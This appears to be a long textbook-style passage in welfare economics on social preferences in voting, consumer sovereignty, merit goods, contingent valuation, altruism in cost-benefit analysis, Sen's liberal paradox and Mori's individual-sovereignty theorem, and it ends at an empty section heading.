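Social pressure can keep people away from the polls too. In *Gender norms, social pressure, and the gender gap in turnout*, Marchese and Schönenberger use the spread of postal voting to study whether local norms against women's suffrage discouraged Swiss women from voting.

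In a few places, people still vote in public. Citizens of the canton of Glarus, for example, gather and decide by a show of hands. Mueller, Gerber and Schaub (2021), in *Democracy Beyond Secrecy*, surveyed them and concluded that the suspected drawbacks of open voting, including social pressure, are exaggerated, as are its supposed advantages. This is reassuring about how people vote in public, but those who dislike the pressure may not attend.

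### Self-interest and policy views

A selfish person can refuse to give money voluntarily and still vote for a tax. All four river residents would vote for a rule that made each of them pay 100 into the fund, because all of them would end up richer. To find out whether self-interest explains policy views, researchers therefore need policies that help some people and hurt others.

Sears, Lau, Tyler and Allen (1980) used a survey from the 1976 American presidential election to see whether people with a personal stake in government jobs programmes, national health insurance or the busing of schoolchildren held different views on these policies. A personal stake made little difference. Ideology, party loyalty and racial attitudes predicted views much better.

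Self-interest has more influence when a policy has a large and obvious effect on a person. Green and Gerken (1989) found that smokers in California were much more opposed to cigarette taxes and smoking bans than otherwise similar non-smokers. Weeden and Kurzban (2017) argue that earlier researchers underestimated self-interest more generally, partly because they controlled for ideology, even though people may adopt an ideology that suits their interests. This objection is fair but hard to test, because people also learn their politics from their parents, whose incomes tend to be similar to their own.

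### Redistribution

Mild inequality aversion can change the result of a vote even if it would not lead anyone to give money away. Suppose three voters have incomes of 100, 50 and 20. A proposed tax would take 12 from the richest voter and 2 from the middle one and give all 14 to the poorest, leaving incomes of 88, 48 and 34. If all three are selfish, the tax loses by two votes to one.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the middle voter loses 2 in money but ends up 10 closer to the richest voter and 16 closer to the poorest. Her utility changes by:

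−2 + (A/2) × 10 + (B/2) × 16 = −2 + 5A + 8B

With the average weights from Nunnari and Pozzi (A = 0.43, B = 0.34), this comes to about 2.9, so she votes yes and the tax passes. A person with the same weights kept her 100 in the river fund example, but this voter supports the tax because it costs her little and others have to pay too. The richest voter would need a B above two thirds to vote yes.

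Swiss citizens have voted on several proposals to redistribute income. Fehr, Epper and Senn measured the social preferences of a broad Swiss sample in experiments and compared them with support for these proposals. Inequality-averse and altruistic people were more likely than selfish people to support redistribution, especially if they had above-average incomes and therefore more to lose. But for proposals that would mainly have cut the incomes of the rich, only inequality aversion made a clear difference, as altruists have no reason to make a rich person poorer unless someone else benefits.

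People also care why incomes differ. In an experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), Americans and Norwegians decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers. Both groups accepted more inequality when it came from differences in how much the workers produced than when it came from luck, and Americans accepted more than Norwegians. Fehr and Charness report that the effect of luck on people's views of fairness differs greatly between cultures, and that biases affect how people judge merit. So two voters who dislike inequality equally can disagree about a tax because they disagree about how rich people got their money.

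### Paying for climate action

A person who gives up income to slow climate change bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. If they meant it, their answer is incompatible with self-interest. In the same survey, 89% of respondents wanted their government to do more, which could also reflect self-interest, since a government can make everyone contribute.

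Respondents also guessed, on average, that 43% of their fellow citizens would agree to contribute. Conditional cooperators may hold back because they wrongly expect others to do so.

But saying yes in a survey costs nothing, so some of these answers may only express approval of an idea. More recent surveys describe specific policies and their costs. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for climate policies depended mainly on whether respondents believed the policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether their own household would lose, so self-interest was only one of the main considerations. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked about a worldwide limit on emissions that would fund a basic income for everyone and be costly for rich countries. About three quarters of Europeans and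 more than half of Americans supported it even after learning what it would cost them.

Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, although surveys had shown majority support for such taxes. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) estimated that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 percentage points. They attributed opposition in the average precinct to resistance to higher energy prices, and most of the differences between precincts to ideology.

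The resistance to higher prices is a problem for the theory of expressive voting as well as for the surveys. A single vote for the tax almost certainly would not change anyone's fuel bill, so people who wanted to express concern for the climate could have voted for it at almost no cost. Many apparently voted as if their own vote would decide the outcome, though some may have been expressing anger about prices.

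## Consumer sovereignty and who judges a person's good

An economist judging whether a carbon tax would have been good for the voters of Washington State must decide whether to rely on the survey answers, the votes or something else. Most welfare economists rely on people's own preferences, a principle called consumer sovereignty. The term covers several claims, and the man who coined it did not hold all of them.

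### Four claims under one name

1. Consumers' demand steers what an economy produces.
2. It ought to: an economy does well to the extent that it gives consumers what they want.
3. Each person is the best judge of their own good.
4. Governments should respect people's choices even when those people judge badly.

Whether demand steers production is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a street market and a state monopoly. Whether people are the best judges of their own good is also partly a factual question. The other two claims are about what economies and governments ought to do.

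A person can hold one of these claims without the others. In the encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty*, Jerome Rothenberg imagines a central authority that uses questionnaires or votes to find out what people want and then produces it. Consumers' wants direct this economy, even if nobody is free to trade. He also imagines an authority that produces whatever suits its own goals and then sets prices at which people will buy all of it. Consumers in this economy choose freely, but only among goods the authority has picked.

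There is some evidence that people know their own wants better than others do. In 2005 Joel Waldfogel found that people valued things they had bought for themselves about 18% more, per dollar spent, than gifts from friends and family. But choosing a gift is not much like prescribing a drug, so the result provides little evidence about purchases that need expert knowledge.

### Hutt's sovereign consumer

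William Harold Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town, introduced the term "consumers' sovereignty" to a wide readership in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He called consumers sovereign as long as they have not handed over to political institutions the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay writes in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* that Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems, and adapted it from John Stuart Mill's idea that individuals are sovereign over themselves. The book's reviewer in *The Economic Journal* admitted that he could not understand the term.

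The comparison between buying and voting was already familiar. In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter described the market as a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote. But some people have far more pennies than others. Hutt saw this problem, and *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (Fellner and Spash, 2014) reports that he wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to make the votes more equal.

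Hutt also seriously doubted that consumers know their own best interests. He thought they acquired most of their tastes from other people and bought largely out of habit. He based his case for consumer sovereignty on liberty and tolerance. Persky (1993) writes in *Retrospectives* that Hutt was concerned with who holds power in a free society and paid only passing attention to maximising consumers' welfare. Evidence that people choose badly therefore does little to weaken his argument.

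It does more damage to the principle that later economists built on his phrase. He had used the phrase in an argument about power, but they turned it into a way of measuring people's good. *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2016) explains that in the welfare economics of the following decades, consumer sovereignty came to mean that only the preferences of rational individuals should count in judging social welfare.

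### From willingness to pay to benefit

The principle enters applied work when economists treat the most a person would pay for something as the benefit she gets from it. If a project improves the quality of a river from q₀ to q₁, a resident with income w would pay up to the amount t that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

v(w − t, q₁) = v(w, q₀)

Suppose her utility is her income multiplied by the river's quality, her income is 100, and the project raises quality from 1 to 1.25. She would pay up to 20 for the project, because 80 × 1.25 = 100, her original utility. This only describes her ranking. An economist who adds that the project is worth 20 *to her* assumes that her ranking measures her good.

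A neighbour with the same tastes but an income of 50 would pay 10. The project passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis if it costs less than 30, the sum of the two residents' figures. The richer resident's wish for a clean river therefore counts twice as much as her neighbour's, as in Fetter's democracy of pennies. Adding the figures requires the further assumption that a unit of money matters equally whoever has it. Rothenberg stresses that consumer sovereignty does not supply this assumption, since it contains no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

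### Wants that producers create

John Kenneth Galbraith, the best-known critic of consumer sovereignty, argued that wants in a rich society are a poor guide to what people need. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, he claimed that the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them, because people want what their neighbours have bought and because producers advertise to create demand. He concluded that nobody can defend production as a way to satisfy wants that it created. He compared people who defend it this way to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

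Galbraith wrote that economists can no longer assume that people are better off when output is higher, because people may also want more. From this fairly modest formal conclusion he drew a large political lesson, that affluent countries should spend less of their income on private goods and more on public services.

Friedrich Hayek agreed with Galbraith that many wants depend on production, but denied that this makes them unimportant. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he observed that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and that nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one. If wants that depend on production were unimportant, he argued, literature and music would be unimportant too, and schools would be wrong to teach children to like poetry. Hayek also denied that a producer can determine what people want, because each competes with many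 others and consumers also learn from one another. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers did have that power.

Hayek is right that a want can be important wherever it came from, but his examples do not solve a problem of measurement. Suppose Otto is content with his old coat until an advertisement persuades him that it looks shabby. He now values a new coat at 80 and buys one for 60. He has gained 20 by his new tastes but wasted 60 by his old ones. If we compare his life before the advertisement with his life after the purchase, he may only have regained the contentment he had lost.

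A girl who learns to love poetry at school has also acquired a taste, but she is unlikely to regret it, while Otto might well wish he had never seen the advertisement. The difference seems to be what people think of their own wants, not whether someone else taught them those wants.

Rothenberg asks whether advertising helps consumers satisfy the wants they already have or changes those wants. If it mostly changes them, he suggests, there is much less reason to organise an economy around consumers' exact wants. It might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap to produce and then persuade people that they want it.

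The argument also applies to public-spirited wants. Charities advertise, schools teach civic duty, and few people would think of paying for a lifeboat if nobody had ever asked them to. Someone who gives less weight to the desire for a new car because a campaign created it needs a separate reason to give full weight to the desire for a new park.

### Merit goods

Governments often supply things that people could buy for themselves. In 1957 the economist Richard Musgrave gave the examples of free school lunches and subsidised housing, which he called merit goods. These are not public goods, because only the child who eats the lunch benefits directly. In his account, a government provides merit goods because it thinks people would otherwise consume too little of them, and it may do so against their wishes. He also suggested that governments might discourage "demerit" goods such as alcohol and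 tobacco.

If each person is the best judge of their own good, the government should give families cash rather than lunches. A family that gets 10 in cash can spend it on lunches or on something it prefers, so it is at least as well off as with 10 worth of lunches. A believer in consumer sovereignty can still defend the lunches on the grounds that parents, rather than the children who eat them, would decide how to spend the cash, or that other people benefit when children are well fed. Musgrave insisted that there were grounds for merit goods beyond these standard arguments.

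His former student Charles McLure called the concept "a normatively empty box", because it had no place in a theory that starts from individual preferences. The Australian economist John Head tried to defend it. *Merit Goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) describes his view that governments that provide merit goods correct for ignorance and bias, and so do not really interfere with consumer sovereignty.

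Other defenders gave up the principle. Economists normally write social welfare as F(u₁, …, u_N), which depends only on individuals' utilities. In 1972 Elisha Pazner proposed including the merit good itself:

F(u₁, …, u_N, M)

Here M is the quantity of the merit good. With this function, more museums can increase social welfare even if every citizen would prefer the money. Critics would see that as a good reason to reject the function. Musgrave did not want a benevolent despot to decide such matters either. He thought people should be able to accept these policies if they deliberated under ideal conditions, but he never clearly explained the underlying theory.

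The practical case for merit goods depends partly on how people use cash. Jesse Cunha (2014) compared Mexican villages that received food with villages that received money, and found no evidence that the money led people to buy unhealthy products. This is evidence against one common argument for aid in kind, but it has little bearing on addictive goods in general, or on donors who give food because they care about hunger and not about the recipient's other wants. In his dictionary entry *Merit Goods*, Musgrave counts such gifts as donors imposing their preferences on recipients.

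*The Economist's Consumer and Individual Well-Being* (2021) notes that Adam Smith, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou thought it part of their job to remind readers that some pleasures are higher than others, while economists today are more likely to feel a duty to oppose that idea.

### Mistakes and inconsistent choices

A shopper who buys contaminated medicine doesn't get what she wanted, even though she chose it. Rothenberg treats rules on labelling and drug safety as support for consumer sovereignty because they bring people's choices closer to what they want. Correcting the wants themselves is more controversial. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop smoking, and an outsider who says which of these she "really" wants is judging her good in her place.

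Some behavioural economists accept this role. They distinguish the utility function that explains a person's choices from another that measures her well-being. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to avoid that by keeping choice as the standard even when choices conflict. They describe a choice by the set of options X and an "ancillary condition" d, a feature of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that a planner should not count as part of the outcome. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. Roughly, they then define:

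x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose an employer's form invites staff to give 0, 10 or 50 a month to charity. Leila gives 10 if that box is already ticked and 0 otherwise. She never gives 50 when a smaller gift is possible. So 0 P* 50 and 10 P* 50, but P* does not rank 0 and 10. Her employer can conclude that forcing her to give 50 would make her worse off, but not whether the ticked box makes her better off.

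P* cannot form a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and offer the person all three. She cannot choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. If her choices satisfy the standard axioms, P* gives the same ranking as ordinary theory.

The drawback is that the more a person's choices depend on the situation, the fewer options P* can rank. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude some choices, such as those people make when someone has confused or manipulated them. This makes the ranking more complete, but someone has to decide which choices to exclude.

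Public-spirited acts also make it hard to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, but the warm glow of having decided to give, or the honour of having neighbours see it, depends on who makes the decision. By this test, such satisfactions look like conditions of choice rather than parts of the outcome, even though they are a large part of what many donors get in return. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line differently, and their method works wherever the line is drawn.

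### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty but does not tie it to satisfying a stable preference ranking. A sovereign, he writes in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, expresses her will and others obey, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight they deserve. He values markets because they give producers a reason to supply whatever people want and will pay for, whether people want it for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason.

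Sugden's standard is opportunity, so a person does better if she has more chances to get whatever she happens to want at the time. She need not be consistent, because she regards her future choices as her own even if she cannot predict them. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) showed that a market can meet this standard even when consumers are not rational, as long as rational traders compete for their business.

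Christian Schubert objected that people sometimes want fewer options, for instance to protect themselves from temptation. Sugden concedes this but considers such cases exceptional. He also doubts that large ranges of goods overwhelm shoppers. Researchers failed to replicate a famous experiment in which customers bought less jam when they had more kinds to sample, and shops with enormous ranges do very well. *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to Sugden's later book, calls his proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it uses too little psychology.

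Evidence on giving suggests that people avoid opportunities more often than Sugden allows. Some Chicago households avoided an extra option by not opening the door after a flyer told them a fundraiser was coming. Some participants in dictator games did the same by taking their money and leaving without playing.

Public goods are a further problem for the rule that more opportunity is better, because no resident can buy a clean river for herself alone. A tax that pays to clean the river leaves her with fewer ways to spend her income and a cleaner river she may not have wanted. The tax takes away some opportunities and adds others, so the rule does not show whether she gains.

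### Consumers and citizens

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that willingness to pay is the wrong measure for many public decisions, even when people choose well. He told his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in the Sierra Nevada. Many of them would have liked to visit the resort, and few wanted to backpack in the wilderness, yet nearly all opposed the plan.

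Sagoff concluded that people have one set of preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and another as citizens, about what the community should do. He regarded citizens' preferences as judgements that can be right or wrong and that people should support with reasons. On this view, adding up what each side would pay mistakenly treats these judgements as personal wants, as if a court decided a murder trial by asking how much the two families would pay for the verdict.

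The students' answers are consistent with a single set of preferences. A student could rank no resort first, a resort that she visits second, and a resort that she does not visit last. She would then oppose the plan but still buy a ski pass if it went ahead. To show that people have two rankings, a researcher would need to find them ranking the same options differently in the two roles. But the objection to measuring judgements in money does not depend on people having two rankings, because even a student with one may oppose the resort because she thinks it is wrong, not because it would make her own life worse.

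Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, shares many of Sagoff's doubts about cost-benefit analysis but thinks Sagoff draws the line in the wrong place. Keat sees both the pursuit of consumption and the protection of nature as values that people share as members of a culture. Citizens have to settle the conflict between the two, and after proper debate they might decide in favour of the resort.

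Economists were less sympathetic to Sagoff. *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, a reply to him in the magazine *Resources*, pointed out that the American Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set up a market in emissions permits and required regular studies of costs and benefits. This shows that legislators found economics useful, but not that willingness to pay can measure a moral judgement. Sagoff later praised permit markets as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, since they can help a country reach a goal its citizens have chosen on other grounds.

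### Asking people what they would pay for nature

The dispute has practical consequences because nobody sells wild valleys or clean seas to the public. Economists therefore ask people what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. They estimated the loss at $2.8 billion, mostly to people who would never visit the coast.

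Answers like these seem to reflect more than self-interest. Nyborg notes that in several such studies, much of what people said they would pay came from altruism or moral commitment rather than their own use of the place.

Nyborg (2000), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus*, gave Sagoff's distinction a formal structure. Each person has a personal well-being function, which she uses when she thinks of herself as a consumer, and a subjective social welfare function, which she uses when she thinks of herself as a citizen. In simplified notation:

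- as a consumer, she ranks options by wᵢ(xᵢ, E)
- as a citizen, she ranks them by Vᵢ(w₁, …, w_N)

Here xᵢ is her own consumption, E is the state of the environment, and Vᵢ is her view of how to weigh everybody's well-being.

Suppose a clean river is worth 30 to each of four residents, and a researcher asks one of them for the most she would pay for it. As a consumer, she answers 30. As a citizen who adds up everyone's well-being, she answers 120 if she expects to pay alone, because that is the four residents' total gain, but 30 if she expects all four to pay the same amount. So the researcher cannot interpret an answer of 120 without knowing which role she had in mind and who she thought would pay.

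An answer of 120 also does not mean that the river would make her 120 better off. If all four residents answer this way and the researcher adds up the figures, the total is 480 for a benefit of 120, which is one form of double counting. A resident who rejects the question, because she thinks nobody should have to buy a clean river, is even harder to include. If the researcher records her answer as zero, the person who feels most strongly about the river may appear not to care about it.

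### The purchase of moral satisfaction

In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch raised a different doubt, that people might be valuing the act of contributing. They asked residents of the Vancouver area what they would pay for better equipment and trained staff for rescue work after disasters. The average answer was about $123. Other residents first heard about a much larger package of environmental services, which included disaster preparedness, and offered about $136 for all of it. When asked how much of this should go to rescue equipment and staff, they gave an average of $14.

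These figures depended more heavily on the order of the questions than they should have if they measured the value of the equipment. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction, which they could get from supporting any good cause, large or small. In a second survey, people generally offered more money for the causes that other respondents found more satisfying to support.

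Critics replied that the descriptions of the goods were too vague, so respondents may have been guessing at what they would get. Someone who has already promised money for a whole package also has less reason to pay for one part of it. That could account for some of the drop to $14, but it does not explain why the package attracted hardly more than the equipment alone. Vague descriptions are a more persuasive explanation for that. Richard Carson later reviewed surveys that varied the size of the good and found that people usually offered more for a larger amount, though the increase is often smaller than one would expect.

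Michael Hanemann defended the surveys in 1994 by arguing that economists do not normally ask why people value something. If a buyer's motives are irrelevant when she pays for a hat, they should not matter when she pays for a wetland either. This argument applies consumer sovereignty consistently, but it leaves open what the respondent is paying for. If her satisfaction comes from contributing, she may get none when the government restores the wetland with tax money, and the researcher should not count that satisfaction as a benefit of the restoration.

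### How the principle changes the verdict on a gift

None of these disputes changes the prediction of what a person will do. An economist predicts a resident's gift from her utility function vᵢ, without using her good Wᵢ. Observing what she gives cannot show whether her ranking measures her good. Consumer sovereignty affects behaviour only indirectly, as when a government that believes in it hands out cash instead of school lunches.

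It does change how we evaluate the gift. The resident with a warm glow of 12 ln(1 + g) gave 19 to the river fund, and 14 when faulty equipment cut the return to each resident to 0.2. The table compares judging these gifts by her own ranking with judging them by money alone.

| | Working equipment | Faulty equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Her gift | 19 | 14 |
| Net cost to her in money | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| Her warm glow | 35.9 | 32.5 |
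| Gain to her three neighbours | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Total by her own ranking | +47.3 | +29.7 |
| Total in money | +11.4 | −2.8 |

If the equipment is faulty, the group loses money on every unit she gives. An economist who judges her good by her own ranking would still approve of the gift, because giving pleases her so much. One who counts only money would call it a waste and might try to stop it. Most people would probably want to tell her about the equipment first, since her pleasure may depend on believing it works.

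Suppose a resident gives her whole 100 out of commitment, in Sen's sense. She thinks she ought to give, takes no pleasure in it, and ends up 60 poorer than if she had kept the money. By the standard of consumer sovereignty she is better off, because she ranked giving above keeping the money. On this view, no well-informed person can make a voluntary sacrifice. An economist who separates her good from her choices can say that she made a sacrifice for her neighbours, and can count the 60 as a cost when deciding whether the river should depend on volunteers or on a tax.

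## Whether concern for others should count in welfare analysis

Consumer sovereignty is easy to apply to people who care only about themselves, because each person's preferences then concern only her own life. Without the assumption of narrow self-interest, the model can also include preferences about how others live. An analyst who judges welfare by people's preferences then has to decide whether to count these too.

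Suppose a project costs 100. It is worth 80 to Ben and is of no direct use to Anna, but she is fond of Ben and would pay 30 for him to have it. If the analyst adds up what the two would pay, the benefits come to 110 and the project should go ahead. If the analyst counts only Ben's benefit, the total is 80 and the project should not go ahead.

### Two kinds of altruism

One way to check is to apply the Pareto principle. As the economist Maya Eden explains it in Simpson's *Can fair decisions be calculated?* (2026), we should choose an option if it makes everyone better off, or at least nobody worse off. The test here is whether Anna and Ben can divide the cost in a way that both prefer to having no project.

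That depends on what Anna cares about. Suppose first that she cares about Ben's welfare as he himself sees it, which economists call pure or non-paternalistic altruism. She would pay 30 for him to gain 80, so she values each unit of his gain at 0.375. But Ben's welfare also falls when he pays. If he pays 80, the most he would agree to, he is no better off than before, and Anna gets nothing for the 20 she has to add. If he pays 75, he gains 5, which is worth about 1.9 to her, but she has to pay 25. No way of splitting the cost suits them both, so the project should fail. The analyst who arrived at 110 included Anna's concern for what Ben gets but left out her concern for what he pays.

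Now suppose Anna wants Ben to have this particular good and does not care how much money he has left. This is paternalistic altruism, because she does not weigh Ben's gains and losses as he would. If Ben pays 75 and Anna pays 25, each of them gains 5, so the project should go ahead and the value of 30 she places on Ben's having the good should count in full.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that Anna values the good for Ben at 30 and counts each 1 he pays as a loss of m. He can pay up to 80, so her concern adds 30 − 80m to the benefits.

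| m | What Anna's concern adds | Total benefit | Can both gain at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 110 | yes |
| 0.1 | 22 | 102 | yes |
| 0.2 | 14 | 94 | no |
| 0.375 | 0 | 80 | no |

Above 0.375, Anna minds Ben's spending more than she values what he gets for it, and her concern counts against the project.

### How far the argument goes

Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that cost-benefit studies should add up only private values, or what each person would pay for her own benefit. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, works out when this is right for pure altruists. If total private value exceeds the cost, the cost can be shared so that everyone's private welfare rises. Pure altruists like to see other people's welfare rise, so they all approve.

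The reverse does not always hold. Suppose Anna values 1 in Ben's pocket as much as 1.2 in her own. Both could then like a package in which Anna pays 5 for a useless project and gives Ben 50. She spends 55 and gets satisfaction worth 60. All the benefit comes from the gift, and they would do better without the project. To rule out such packages, Bergstrom starts from a distribution of money that no transfer could improve in everyone's view.

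Even then, private values can be too strict a test of a large project. Suppose Ben has only 10, and a project would double the welfare he gets from each unit of money. He would pay at most 5 for it, because having 5 with the project is as good as having 10 without it. If it costs 6, it fails the private test. But suppose Anna values each unit of Ben's welfare at 0.8. She would not give him cash, because each unit she gave would be worth only 0.8 to her. But she would pay the 6 for the project, because raising his welfare from 10 to 20 is worth 8 to her. The private test is more reliable for small changes. Bergstrom proves that, under standard technical conditions, if a small increase in a public good fails the test, it cannot benefit everybody.

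The largest sums are at stake in public safety. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) showed that, in a utilitarian analysis, the value of safety should fully include people's concern for others only if that concern is exclusively "safety-focused", meaning that they want others to be safe but are indifferent to everything else that affects those others' welfare. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to other kinds and degrees of altruism.

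*The Value of Human Life* argues that government agencies overlook safety-focused altruism when they put a value on saving a life. This criticism is fair if such altruism is common. But few people can be completely indifferent to what safer roads cost a poor family, so the right amount to include is probably above zero but below the full five-fold figure.

What people say they would pay depends on who else they think will pay, as with the river residents in Nyborg's model, so surveys could avoid part of the problem by stating how the cost will be shared. In one of Bergstrom's examples, a larger flat is worth $150 a month to each member of a couple, including $50 for the other's sake. These values add up to $300, yet both would regret moving if they split an extra rent of $250. Asked what they would pay if they split the extra rent equally, each says $100. The total is then $200, less than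 the extra rent, which correctly implies that they should not move.

Michael Hanemann thought economists should not concern themselves with a buyer's motives, and he objected to Milgrom's conclusion for that reason. But the double-counting argument is that a survey should record all altruistic motives, including the wish to spare other people expense, not that it should dismiss them. The argument is harder to apply to a question about saving the whooping crane, because it is hard to tell which part of the answer is a private value.

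### Preferences that some philosophers would exclude

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected to double counting, but on grounds of equality. In the 1970s he distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will enjoy herself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose 40 people in a town want a swimming pool and 50 want a theatre. If 20 others, who would use neither, back the pool because they admire athletes, it wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin thought that nobody's claim on public resources should depend on whether other people think well of them, as the swimmers' claim does here. He also had a worse case in mind, in which a majority thinks a minority deserves less.

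Anna's double counting was an arithmetic mistake, since it led to a project that neither she nor Ben would want to pay for. Counting the admirers of athletes involves no such mistake because they do prefer the pool, so an analyst who leaves them out needs a moral reason.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi gave a different reason that covers fewer cases. In a 1977 essay, he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. This argument does not exclude benevolent preferences, though Harsanyi later accepted excluding all external preferences.

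In *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, Tuzet applies a similar distinction to the Pareto principle, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others.

Excluding all external preferences has a serious drawback, because it removes most of what motivated the altruistic voters and many of the supporters of redistribution discussed in earlier sections. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) wants economists to count people's views about equity, and quotes a similar appeal by Fehr and Charness, who ask how a discipline committed to respecting preferences can ignore these ones. He also points out that market behaviour may not reveal such views. When one person's choice has almost no effect on the overall distribution, someone who cares deeply about equality may shop and work exactly as a selfish person would,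 but choose a different tax system if she could decide it.

Manski accepts that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination against certain groups, and his general framework can include those preferences too. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom he also quotes, explains that economists usually leave out altruism and jealousy so that what people get does not depend on whether others love or hate them.

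### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants Prude to read it, because it might do Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

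| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

A liberal society lets each man decide what he reads. Between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, society follows Prude's preference that nobody read it. Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, society follows Lewd's preference to read it. By transitivity, society should prefer Lewd reading it to Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle requires the opposite.

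The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the two men would have no shared preference that could override their separate decisions.

Critics replied that Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. This is possible, but someone would have to check what both read in private, and a person can value his liberty too much to want such a deal.

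### Mori's sovereignty axiom

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, asks what follows if society protects private choices completely and gives up the Pareto principle. As before, zᵢ is everything that happens to person i. People and society rank lotteries over what happens to everyone, and they do so by expected utility. The axiom is:

*Individual sovereignty*: if two lotteries differ only in what happens to i, society ranks them as i does.

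Other people's outcomes must be the same in both lotteries, including how they are correlated with one another. Society can violate the axiom even if it agrees with a person about which outcomes are good. A passenger and the government both want the passenger to avoid injury, but if the government is more cautious than he is and makes him wear a seat belt, it overrules him about a risk to himself.

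Mori also needs a condition on individual preferences, mutual independence. It says that a person does not care how her own outcome is correlated with other people's. This is equivalent to being able to split her utility into two parts:

Uᵢ = sᵢ(zᵢ) + rᵢ(everyone else's outcomes)

Here sᵢ is her self-regarding utility and rᵢ her other-regarding utility. Under these assumptions, a society respects individual sovereignty exactly when its welfare function has the form:

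W = a₁s₁(z₁) + a₂s₂(z₂) + … + a_N s_N(z_N)

All the weights aᵢ are positive. The other-regarding parts have disappeared, and they can influence society only through the weights. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two lotteries that give i the same chances and give everyone else the same chances, and differ only in how the two are correlated. By mutual independence, i is indifferent between them. By sovereignty, so is society. Society's utility therefore also splits into a part for i and a part for everyone else, and this is true of every i.
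2. Move from any outcome to any other by changing one person's situation at a time. Each step changes society's utility by an amount that depends only on the person whose situation changes. So society's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each person.
3. When only i is affected, society must rank lotteries as i does. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and scale, so i's term is sᵢ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that makes no difference.

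Mori gets a similar result when people disagree about probabilities, as long as society defers to them only on lotteries whose odds everyone agrees on.

Mutual independence excludes inequality-averse people, one of the most common types in the experiments. Suppose Anna and a stranger will each get either 0 or 100. One coin toss gives both of them 100 or both of them nothing. Another gives 100 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each has an even chance of 100 in both cases, so mutual independence requires Anna to be indifferent between the tosses. But if she is inequality-averse, with the average weights found by Nunnari and Pozzi, her expected utility is 50 from the first toss and only 11.5 from the second. Because she cares about the gap between the two payoffs, her utility can't be split into one part that depends on her own payoff and another that depends on the stranger's.

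The axiom also restricts little where one person's outcome cannot change alone. Mori's example has three people and three houses. Nobody can move without someone else moving too, so no two allocations differ only in what happens to one person. Sovereignty therefore places no restriction on how society ranks the allocations. With a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time, and the theorem holds again.

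Like the three houses, a public good such as the clean river cannot change for one resident alone. Sovereignty therefore requires society to respect how each resident spends her own money, but lets it value a clean river as much or as little as it likes. The theorem settles least about public goods, which are the subject of most disputes over altruism.

### The cost in unanimity

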